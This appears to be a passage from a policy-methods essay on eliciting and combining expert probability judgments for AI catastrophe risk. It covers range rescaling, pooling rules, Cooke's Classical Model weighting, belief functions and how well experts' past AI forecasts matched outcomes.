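Roulette lets the expert see the whole distribution and move chips until it looks right. Haran tested a similar method, in which people assign every bin a probability so that the total is 100%. The resulting ranges contained the true value significantly more often than the same people's 90% intervals or their 5th and 95th percentiles. Filling every bin makes it harder to ignore unlikely values, though some people may build a distribution around their first guess. The bins can also influence the answer, since an expert whose bins stop at 40 volunteers may never consider 60.

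### Rescaling a range and fitting a curve

Experts who answer the four-point question choose their own confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side of the range in proportion. For a lowest value *L*, a best guess *B*, a highest value *U* and a stated confidence of 70%, the 90% limits are:

- Lower: *B* − (*B* − *L*) × 90/70 = 18 − 7 × 90/70 = 9
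- Upper: *B* + (*U* − *B*) × 90/70 = 18 + 14 × 90/70 = 36

The engineer's 70% range of 11 to 32 thus becomes a 90% range of 9 to 36. The stretching factor used here, 90/70 or about 1.29, is only a convention. On a bell curve, the central 90% is about 1.59 times as wide as the central 70%, and that factor would give a range of about 7 to 40. Rescaling also cannot correct overconfidence. If the engineer's "70% sure" ranges contain the truth only half the time, the new 90% range will be too narrow as well.

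The analyst still needs *p*, the chance of 30 or more successes, and three points do not give it directly. One way to get it is to treat 9, 18 and 36 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and fit a curve through them. Since 18 is twice 9 and 36 is twice 18, a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the number) fits exactly. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

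σ = ln(36/18) / 1.645 ≈ 0.42

The threshold of 30 lies ln(30/18) / 0.42 ≈ 1.21 standard deviations above the middle, and a bell curve has about 11% of its area beyond that point, so *p* is about 0.11. An expert's stated percentiles rarely match such a curve exactly, so software looks for the curve whose percentiles come closest, often by minimising the squared differences.

The shape of the curve is an additional assumption. Suppose the analyst instead spreads the 45% probability evenly between 18 and 36. The chance of a result below 30 is then 0.5 + 0.45 × 12/18 = 0.80, which makes *p* 0.20. Both curves match everything the engineer said. If mandatory testing lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.25 and *s* is 0.02, testing prevents an expected loss of about 0.8 billion dollars with the first curve and 1.4 billion with the second. Testing costs 1 billion dollars, so the policy would depend on the analyst's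 choice of curve.

Feedback can prevent this. The interviewer shows the engineer both curves and asks whether the chance of 30 successes is about one in nine or one in five. The engineer may prefer one curve or want to revise the original limits.

The expert's reasons for an answer belong in the record as well. Morgan likes to bring a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out that an answer conflicts with some group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten those results and changes the answer. More often, the expert knows them and distrusts the group's instruments. An explanation like that can later show why two experts' ranges don't overlap.

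Rescaling and curve-fitting suit a quantity that a trial will reveal, such as the number of successful volunteers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) fit distributions to a most likely value and a confidence interval even for probabilities. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which happen often enough that someone could eventually count how many succeed. No one can make such a count for *s*, the chance of severe harm after a dangerous release. The interviewer should instead ask for the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, as with the half-seen die, and the analyst should not rescale them.

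### Very small probabilities

An expert who thinks a disaster is very unlikely may answer "1%" only because 1 is the smallest whole number above zero. The number is then little more than a translation of "unlikely", and such words are extremely vague. In a case Morgan reports, members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 across members. The highest probability they would call "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000, and the two sets of answers overlapped.

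Suppose an expert believes the chance of severe harm under voluntary testing is 1 in 5,000 but writes 1%. The calculated expected loss rises from $0.2 billion to $10 billion. Mandatory testing costs $1 billion, so at 1 in 5,000 it could not be worth the cost even if it removed all the risk, while at 1% it would be worth the cost if it removed just over a tenth of the risk.

The answer scale can cause the problem. A slider that moves in whole percentage points has no position for 1 in 5,000, and one roulette chip is worth 5%. The interviewer can ask for odds instead ("one in how many?") or offer a scale on which each step is ten times less likely than the one before. But such a scale can also influence answers. If it runs from one in ten to one in a billion, it makes tiny probabilities look normal, and people who have no idea may pick the middle, one in 100,000. It therefore helps to ask on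 two scales and show the expert any contradiction.

Comparisons with familiar risks can help the expert judge how large a probability is, provided both risks are expressed in the same unit. As Murray and colleagues note in their account of risk modelling, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours. That is about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. An expert who compares "one in a billion" directly with the yearly chance of an AI disaster is off by a factor of nearly 9,000, because the aviation figure is per hour. A single comparison can also anchor the expert's estimate, so the interviewer should use several from different parts of the scale and ask whether the disaster is more or less likely than each.

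*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that asks for comparisons of this kind and works out a range from the person's choices. In four experiments covering perception, knowledge and a forecasting task, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses, compared with eight formats that ask for values directly. It is unclear whether this advantage extends to very rare disasters.

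A tree can avoid some of the difficulty. With the lowest values in the testing example, the chance of severe harm under voluntary testing is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, yet no expert had to estimate a probability below 1 in 100. But the errors multiply too, so if each of the three values is twice as high as it should be, the product is eight times as high as it should be.

Practice questions are little help with small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives 100 unrelated events a chance of 1 in 1,000 each, and none of them happens. If the expert is right, the chance of seeing no events is 90%. If the true probability of each event is ten times higher, that chance is still 37%. The expert would need to answer thousands of questions to reliably distinguish the two cases.

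### When an interview is the wrong tool

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, discusses when interviews like these make sense and warns against using them as a cheap replacement for research. If the government can run the volunteer trial before it has to decide, it should, because twenty more interviews would only add more opinions about the result.

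His other main warning is that people can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it. In his talk, he is most doubtful about questions that depend on how individuals and societies behave, and less doubtful about those that natural science and well-tested models can largely answer. By this standard, an interview is a fairly good way to estimate the volunteers' success rate, but a much worse way to estimate whether a company will evade a halt or whether a terrorist group will try to use a released model. The two numbers that experts are least qualified to estimate, *r* and *s*, affect the expected loss as much as *p* does.

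People who run elicitations reply that they can test how good an expert's judgments are. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), who call validation the cornerstone of science, use the Classical Model, which scores experts on seed questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The method was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and they point to a review of 33 professional studies done after 2006. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) responds to two critics of the method, Bolger and Rowe, and objects that their evaluation did not use the public data on experts' performance. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, nevertheless shares some of Bolger and Rowe's reservations about seed questions.

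The Classical Model's record is good evidence that expert judgment can be tested, but it is less helpful for AI catastrophes. An engineer's forecasts of earlier trials are decent evidence of how well they will forecast the next one, but we have no supply of similar, quickly settled questions for testing forecasts of what a terrorist group would do with an unreleased model. Also, according to *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, almost none of the method choices an organiser has to make has good empirical support.

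Another reply is that governments often cannot wait. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends formal elicitation as one of the only options when a policy must be made before there is conclusive evidence. Morgan agrees that well-conducted interviews can help then. A minister who refuses to ask experts will still act on somebody's guess about *r*, probably without writing it down. That is a good reason to record the guess and keep its range wide, but it doesn't make the people who guessed experts on *r*. A ministry might learn more from how companies behaved under earlier inspection laws.

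## Combining the judgments of several experts

After the interviews, the analyst has a probability or a range from each expert but usually needs a single one for the tree. Pooling combines the experts' probabilities into one with a formula, and the choice of formula can change the result a great deal. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, cites a study in which AI sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) at 0.1%, while a group concerned about AI put it at 25%. The plain average is 12.6%.

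Another common formula is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The geometric mean is √(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.018, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%.

### What each average assumes

The plain average makes sense if you think one of the experts is right and have no idea which. Suppose one estimate is 0.1%, the other is 25%, and the loss would be 1,000. If each expert has an even chance of being right, the expected loss is half of 1 plus half of 250, or 125.5, which is also what the average probability of 12.55% gives. The average depends mostly on the high estimate. If the low estimate fell from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average would only fall from 12.55% to 12.5%. The average also depends heavily on which experts are included. With nine sceptics and one worried expert, it is only 2.6%.

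The geometric mean of the odds suits experts who all read the same evidence with some error, where an error is as likely to double the odds as to halve them. It gives very low estimates much more influence. A sceptic who said one in a billion would pull the pooled estimate down to about 0.002%, and one who said exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others thought.

The two formulas also respond differently to news. Suppose an incident convinces both groups that the odds of catastrophe are ten times higher than they thought. With the geometric mean, the analyst gets 15.4% whether the pooling comes before or after the update. With the plain average, pooling first gives 59% and updating first gives 39%. The geometric rule's consistency is known as external Bayesianity. (Lohn explains it as getting the same answer in whatever order the analyst combines the experts, but in his example the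 plain average does that too.)

For the sceptics and the concerned group, the plain average seems more suitable, because their disagreement doesn't look like random error. Lohn notes that the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are useful. Still, the plain average gives each side an even chance of being right, which is a judgment, and the analyst should say who made it.

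### When to keep the spread

Sometimes it is better not to pool the experts' judgments, because a minister who sees only a pooled figure will not learn that the choice of policy depends on which expert is right. Suppose that in the testing example *p* is 0.08 and mandatory testing lowers *r* from 0.6 to 0.25. Testing then prevents an expected loss of 28 × *s* billion dollars and costs 1 billion. One biosecurity specialist puts *s* at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.10, so the expected loss prevented is 0.28 billion or 2.8 billion, and testing is worthwhile only on the second estimate. Pooling by the plain average of *s* gives 1.54 billion, which favours testing, but pooling by the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.91 billion, which doesn't.

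A simple check is to work out the best option separately for each expert. If both specialists had put *s* above 1/28, or about 3.6%, testing would be the best option for each of them and under either average. If the experts' numbers favour different options, the analyst should show the minister the separate results. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* mentions a more radical argument, by Le Cozannet and colleagues, that no single probability distribution for future sea levels is adequate because what experts know is compatible with too many different ones.

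### Averaging ranges

Averaging the limits of experts' ranges can be misleading. Suppose two engineers predict how many of the 100 volunteers will succeed. One gives a 90% range of 5 to 15 and the other 35 to 45. Averaging the limits gives 20 to 30, a range that both engineers think is almost certainly wrong. It also implies that *p*, the chance of 30 or more successes, is about 5%. If the analyst instead averages the two full distributions, about half the probability lies near 10 and half near 40, so *p* is about 50%.

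*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls averaging the limits "a very common and rather severe mistake". In one of its examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 49 studies, averaging the middle estimates typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the middle of the averaged distributions did. So asking experts for full ranges is useful even if the ministry only wants a best guess.

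### Letting the experts talk

The two engineers may disagree only because one of them assumed that the model's safeguards were on. They can discover this by talking, but not by applying a formula to their judgments. In a meeting, though, people may defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. The common group procedures are different ways to get the benefits of discussion while limiting this deference.

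In Delphi, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s and others have since applied to AI policy, the experts never need to meet:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary, such as the median and the middle half of the answers, with the reasons people gave.
3. The experts revise their answers if they wish, and those far from the median explain why.
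4. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop changing much, and report the final median and spread.

Anonymity protects a junior expert who disagrees with a famous one. But experts may move toward the median just because it is the median, in which case the narrower spread doesn't mean anyone has learned anything.

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA procedure, a modified Delphi that does not aim for agreement, in their workshop on AI and cybercrime. The experts investigate the question and answer it alone, then discuss each other's answers to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers aggregate these with a formula. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups, because groups of more than five tend to waste some members' opinions, and separated those from the same organisation. Each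 exercise got five minutes of discussion and two and a half minutes for the final estimate. That was probably too short, given that two experts misunderstood the question until after the workshop and the experts' opinions diverged widely.

The Sheffield framework combines judgments through discussion instead of a formula, and ends with a distribution the group agrees on. The experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then shows them all, and the group discusses why they differ. Finally, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, fits a distribution to the answer and shows the group what it implies. The experts have to agree on what this observer would believe, but they can keep their own views. The group can take into account that one member ran a trial that another has only read about, which an equal-weight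 average ignores. However, the outcome depends heavily on the facilitator, and a single agreed distribution hides the disagreement unless the report also includes the initial private judgments.

For the volunteer trial, any of these methods would probably help, since much of the disagreement is about details that people can clear up. For *s*, IDEA seems the safest choice because it records what each expert thought after hearing the others, whereas pressing a sceptic and a worried expert to agree would produce a number that neither believes.

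### Weighting experts by a test

Some experts are much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke's Classical Model measures this with seed questions and gives the better experts more weight. It bases each expert's weight on their calibration score multiplied by their information score.

For each seed question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, and for a well-calibrated expert the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. As Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, explain, the score compares these shares, *p*ᵢ, with the shares actually observed, *s*ᵢ (not the *p* and *s* of the testing tree). For *n* seed questions, the analyst calculates

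*T* = 2*n* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

and the calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as *T*. A bin with no true values adds zero to the sum.

Suppose that, over ten questions, the true values fall 0, 5, 5 and 0 times in the four bins. Then *T* = 20 × ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 2.1, and the score is about 0.55. Counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 give a *T* of 6.2 and a score of about 0.10, while counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4 give a *T* of 27.3 and a score of about 0.000005. An expert with one miss on each side (1, 4, 4, 1) gets 0.83, more than one with no misses, because 90% ranges that never miss may be too wide. The chi-square formula is accurate only when there are many questions, so with ten the score is more useful for ranking experts than as an exact probability.

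An expert could get a decent calibration score with enormous, useless ranges, and the information score is there to prevent this. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with an even spread over the whole scale:

information = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is the share of the scale that bin *i* covers. On a scale from 0 to 100 volunteers, percentiles of 6, 20 and 50 score about 0.6, percentiles of 9, 18 and 36 score about 1.0, and percentiles of 16, 18 and 20 score about 2.6. The analyst averages this over the seed questions. Three invented experts with those averages would get these weights:

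| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 77% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 23% |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.6 | 0.00001 | 0% |

Expert C, who sounds the most certain, has no influence. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores only by factors of two or three, so calibration usually determines the weights. The method also gives zero weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a set minimum. With this cutoff, experts get the highest expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

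### Do the weights help?

A fair test of performance weights uses questions that the analyst did not use to set them. The catastrophes and other quantities that a study is about can seldom be checked in time, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies, using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

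Performance-weighted combinations scored higher overall than equal-weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, although their calibration was somewhat worse. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. The gain in information more than made up for this difference in the combined score. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so 0.43 isn't bad, but a ministry that mainly fears missing the worst case may not want to accept worse calibration to get narrower ranges.

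Researchers have long disagreed about whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) left out one seed question at a time and, according to Colson and Cooke, found no significant difference between the two methods in 40 studies.

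Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and gives a coin example. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the pooled chance of the missing tail drops from 50% to 32%. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pooled chance of heads to 32%. The argument is sound, but the example uses simpler weights than Cooke's, so it doesn't show how large the bias was in Lin and Cheng's data.

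Cooke invented the method and helped write most of the studies in its favour. These studies usually judge the weights by the same two scores used to set them. The method also has some support from a different measure. Eggstaff and colleagues split the older studies in every possible way and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. The predictions reuse the same few thousand answers, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests, but it still fairly clearly favours performance weighting.

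There is better evidence that the differences between experts are real. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If the differences were only luck, the shuffled panels would score about as well as the real ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffles. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard test of calibration, so equal weighting usually gives most of the weight to people who judge their own uncertainty poorly. But an individual expert's weight can still change greatly with the choice of seed questions. In a study of ice sheets with 16 seed questions, seven experts each went from no weight to all of it depending on which 13 questions the analyst used.

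### A precedent from climate science

That study also shows how governments can get usable ranges for something nobody has observed. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, asked 22 experts how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea levels. Computer models of the ice were too limited to answer this alone. In two workshops, one in Washington and one near London, the experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered privately. On the second day they saw the pooled results and could revise their answers, but few did.

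If the world is 2°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, the pooled median estimate of the ice's contribution to sea-level rise is 26 cm, with a 90% range of 3 to 81 cm. With 5°C of warming, the median is 51 cm and the range is 7 to 178 cm. When the other causes of sea-level rise are included, the 90% range for 5°C extends above 2 metres. Bamber and colleagues concluded that coastal planners should prepare for rises of that size. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the top of the range more than the median.

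The method uses formulas, but the result still depends on a judgment about which experts to give weight. The cutoff that maximised the combined score would have given weight to only two experts. Bamber and colleagues chose a lower cutoff, which gave weight to eight, so that experts from both workshops would influence the result. This made the ranges moderately wider and hardly changed the score. The compromise seems sensible, and they report it openly.

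They also asked experts about dependence, such as how likely extremely high surface melting in Greenland is if ice discharge there is extremely high. Including these answers raised the estimates by roughly 15%. An analyst could ask the same kind of question about *p* and *s*. The experts' ranges were wider than in a similar study six years earlier because research had revealed new ways for the ice to collapse. More research on AI could also widen experts' ranges, so a government that pays for it should not assume that they will shrink.

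### What could seed questions for AI catastrophe be?

Glaciologists can draw seed questions from satellite measurements of ice loss, but seed questions for an AI catastrophe have to come from the steps before it. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing an experiment that would settle the real question if anyone could run it, then looking for similar experiments that are finished but unpublished. They also recommend having a specialist in the field on the team.

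For *p*, this could work fairly well. A developer or government institute could ask the engineers to predict the results of finished but unpublished trials like the one with 100 volunteers. For *r*, the questions might come from other regulated industries, such as in what share of factories the first compulsory inspections found a serious breach, or how many banks missed the deadline for a new safety rule. The answers are in official records, though an expert on AI companies might do badly on such questions and still judge those companies well. For *s*, the questions could cover smaller events, such as how many cyberattacks shut down a hospital in a given year, or how many known plots to use biological weapons got as far as a laboratory.

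None of these tests measures how well someone can judge the step from a serious incident to a trillion-dollar disaster. The sceptics and the concerned group could get identical scores on every test and still disagree about the probability of the disaster by a factor of 250. It seems reasonable to use performance weights for *p*, where the test resembles the task, to compare them with equal weights for *r*, and to keep the spread of estimates for *s*. Even in the ice study, the test differed greatly from the task, since experts were scored on known quantities and then made estimates for the year 2300.

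### Belief and plausibility

Lohn suggests separating what experts know from what they don't by describing each expert's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the half-seen die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The single probability, 1/3 for the die, is the first number divided by the sum of the first two.

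The same probability can come from very different triplets. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance at all, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is a mathematical possibility that nobody checked with the two groups, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that their Beliefs differ too.

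Lohn describes two rules for combining experts who have independent evidence, both of which multiply the experts' numbers. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, and the other assigns 20% and 80%. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert expects catastrophe and the other doesn't. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

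The results depend heavily on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%:

| What the rest means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
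| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The only diagnosis they share is the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else as conflict, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

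Defenders of the rule can answer that the result is strange because each doctor called the other's diagnosis impossible. If the analyst sets aside 10% of each doctor's judgment as ignorance, meningitis and concussion get about 47% each and the tumour only 1%. Yager's rule also avoids the problem, because it counts nearly all of the doctors' combined judgment as ignorance. Still, an answer that swings from 100% to 1% after a small adjustment is a poor basis for a law, and Lohn accepts that these methods can produce paradoxes.

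The assumption that experts have independent evidence is a more ordinary problem for AI. Suppose ten experts have all read the same alarming paper, and each has the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Both rules count that paper ten times and raise Belief in catastrophe from 15% to 80%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean, which would leave Belief at 15%.

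The result also depends on the starting probability. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem with an initial 50% chance of catastrophe, so estimates of 15% and 20% both count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started from 1%, and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability under Bayes' theorem would be 81%.

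Cooke and colleagues would use ordinary probabilities, and Lohn admits that experts may be less accurate with triplets because they have had less practice with them. The triplets seem more useful in the interview than in the calculation. Dempster's rule can turn expert estimates of 0.15 and 0.20 into a Belief and a Plausibility that are both 0.042, so an analyst should not enter these in the tree as the lower and upper limits of a probability. But Lohn's two extra questions, about how strong the evidence is for and against the event, take only a few minutes. If the specialist who puts *s* at 0.10 answers with [0.01, 0.09, 0.90], the minister learns that the figure is based on very little evidence and that a study of past attacks might change it. If the specialist answered with [0.10, 0.90, 0], that would be a claim that there is nothing left to find out.

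## How accurate expert estimates about AI have been

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. Most are about test scores, and one set is about a laboratory trial much like the invented one with 100 volunteers. They are fairly good evidence of how well experts judge *p*, the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, but much weaker evidence of how well experts judge *s*, the chance of severe harm after a release.

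### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about the year 2100, and could earn money by persuading one another.

AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on the risk of extinction. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they had months to argue.

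Nobody can score those answers yet, but 38 of the shorter-term questions now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI, most obviously on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

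| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that affected every row. Someone who underestimated that improvement would have got all four questions wrong.

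Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

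Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The questions somewhat favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A ministry that wants to predict next year's benchmark scores should probably extend the current trend first and then ask experts why that forecast might be wrong.

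FRI also tested whether people who forecast the near future more accurately gave different estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This was a weak test, because 38 questions may be too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Still, giving more weight to forecasters with better records is useful for estimating extinction risk only if skill on short-term questions carries over, and so far there is no sign that it does.

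### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 FRI began monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), there had been little systematic work on what these groups expect from AI and why.

In the late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the institute's 2025 biorisk study, experts also expected AI to match virologists on a virology test later than it did.

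According to a reader's comment under the article on the panel, the programming benchmark had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert's estimate of 14% amounts to about two problems. Missing by about three problems is a real error, but a benchmark this small is a weak basis for judging a whole panel.

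The next check gave a similar result on a better-known measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When a survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase both groups expected by the end of the year.

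Panellists have slightly raised their ratings of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They gave these ratings in 2025 and 2026, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had considered fast AI progress less likely than the experts had in the tournament, raised their ratings more.

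FRI misread its own survey question when it first reported one of the panel's best-known results, that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid. FRI corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. An analyst who had put the original figure into a tree would have treated a predicted vote share as the probability of rapid progress.

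### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial in the summer of 2025 that resembles the test for *p* in the invented example. For eight weeks, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers commonly use.

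FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. The medians below come from Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column shows the relative uplift, which is the second figure divided by the first.

| | Internet alone | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
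| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the success rates, the virologists were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. Perhaps virologists have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the forecasts, the three groups came out in the same order more than 75% of the time, which is at most weak evidence that the order is real.

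The ranking also depends on which estimate you compare. The virologists badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their medians imply the smallest relative uplift, which was also the closest to the result. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians isn't quite the same as the median forecaster's ratio. A government deciding whether to restrict a model wants to know how much the model adds, and it isn't clear that the virologists were the worst at estimating that.

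The trial's ratio of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models may have cut novices' success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few novices succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

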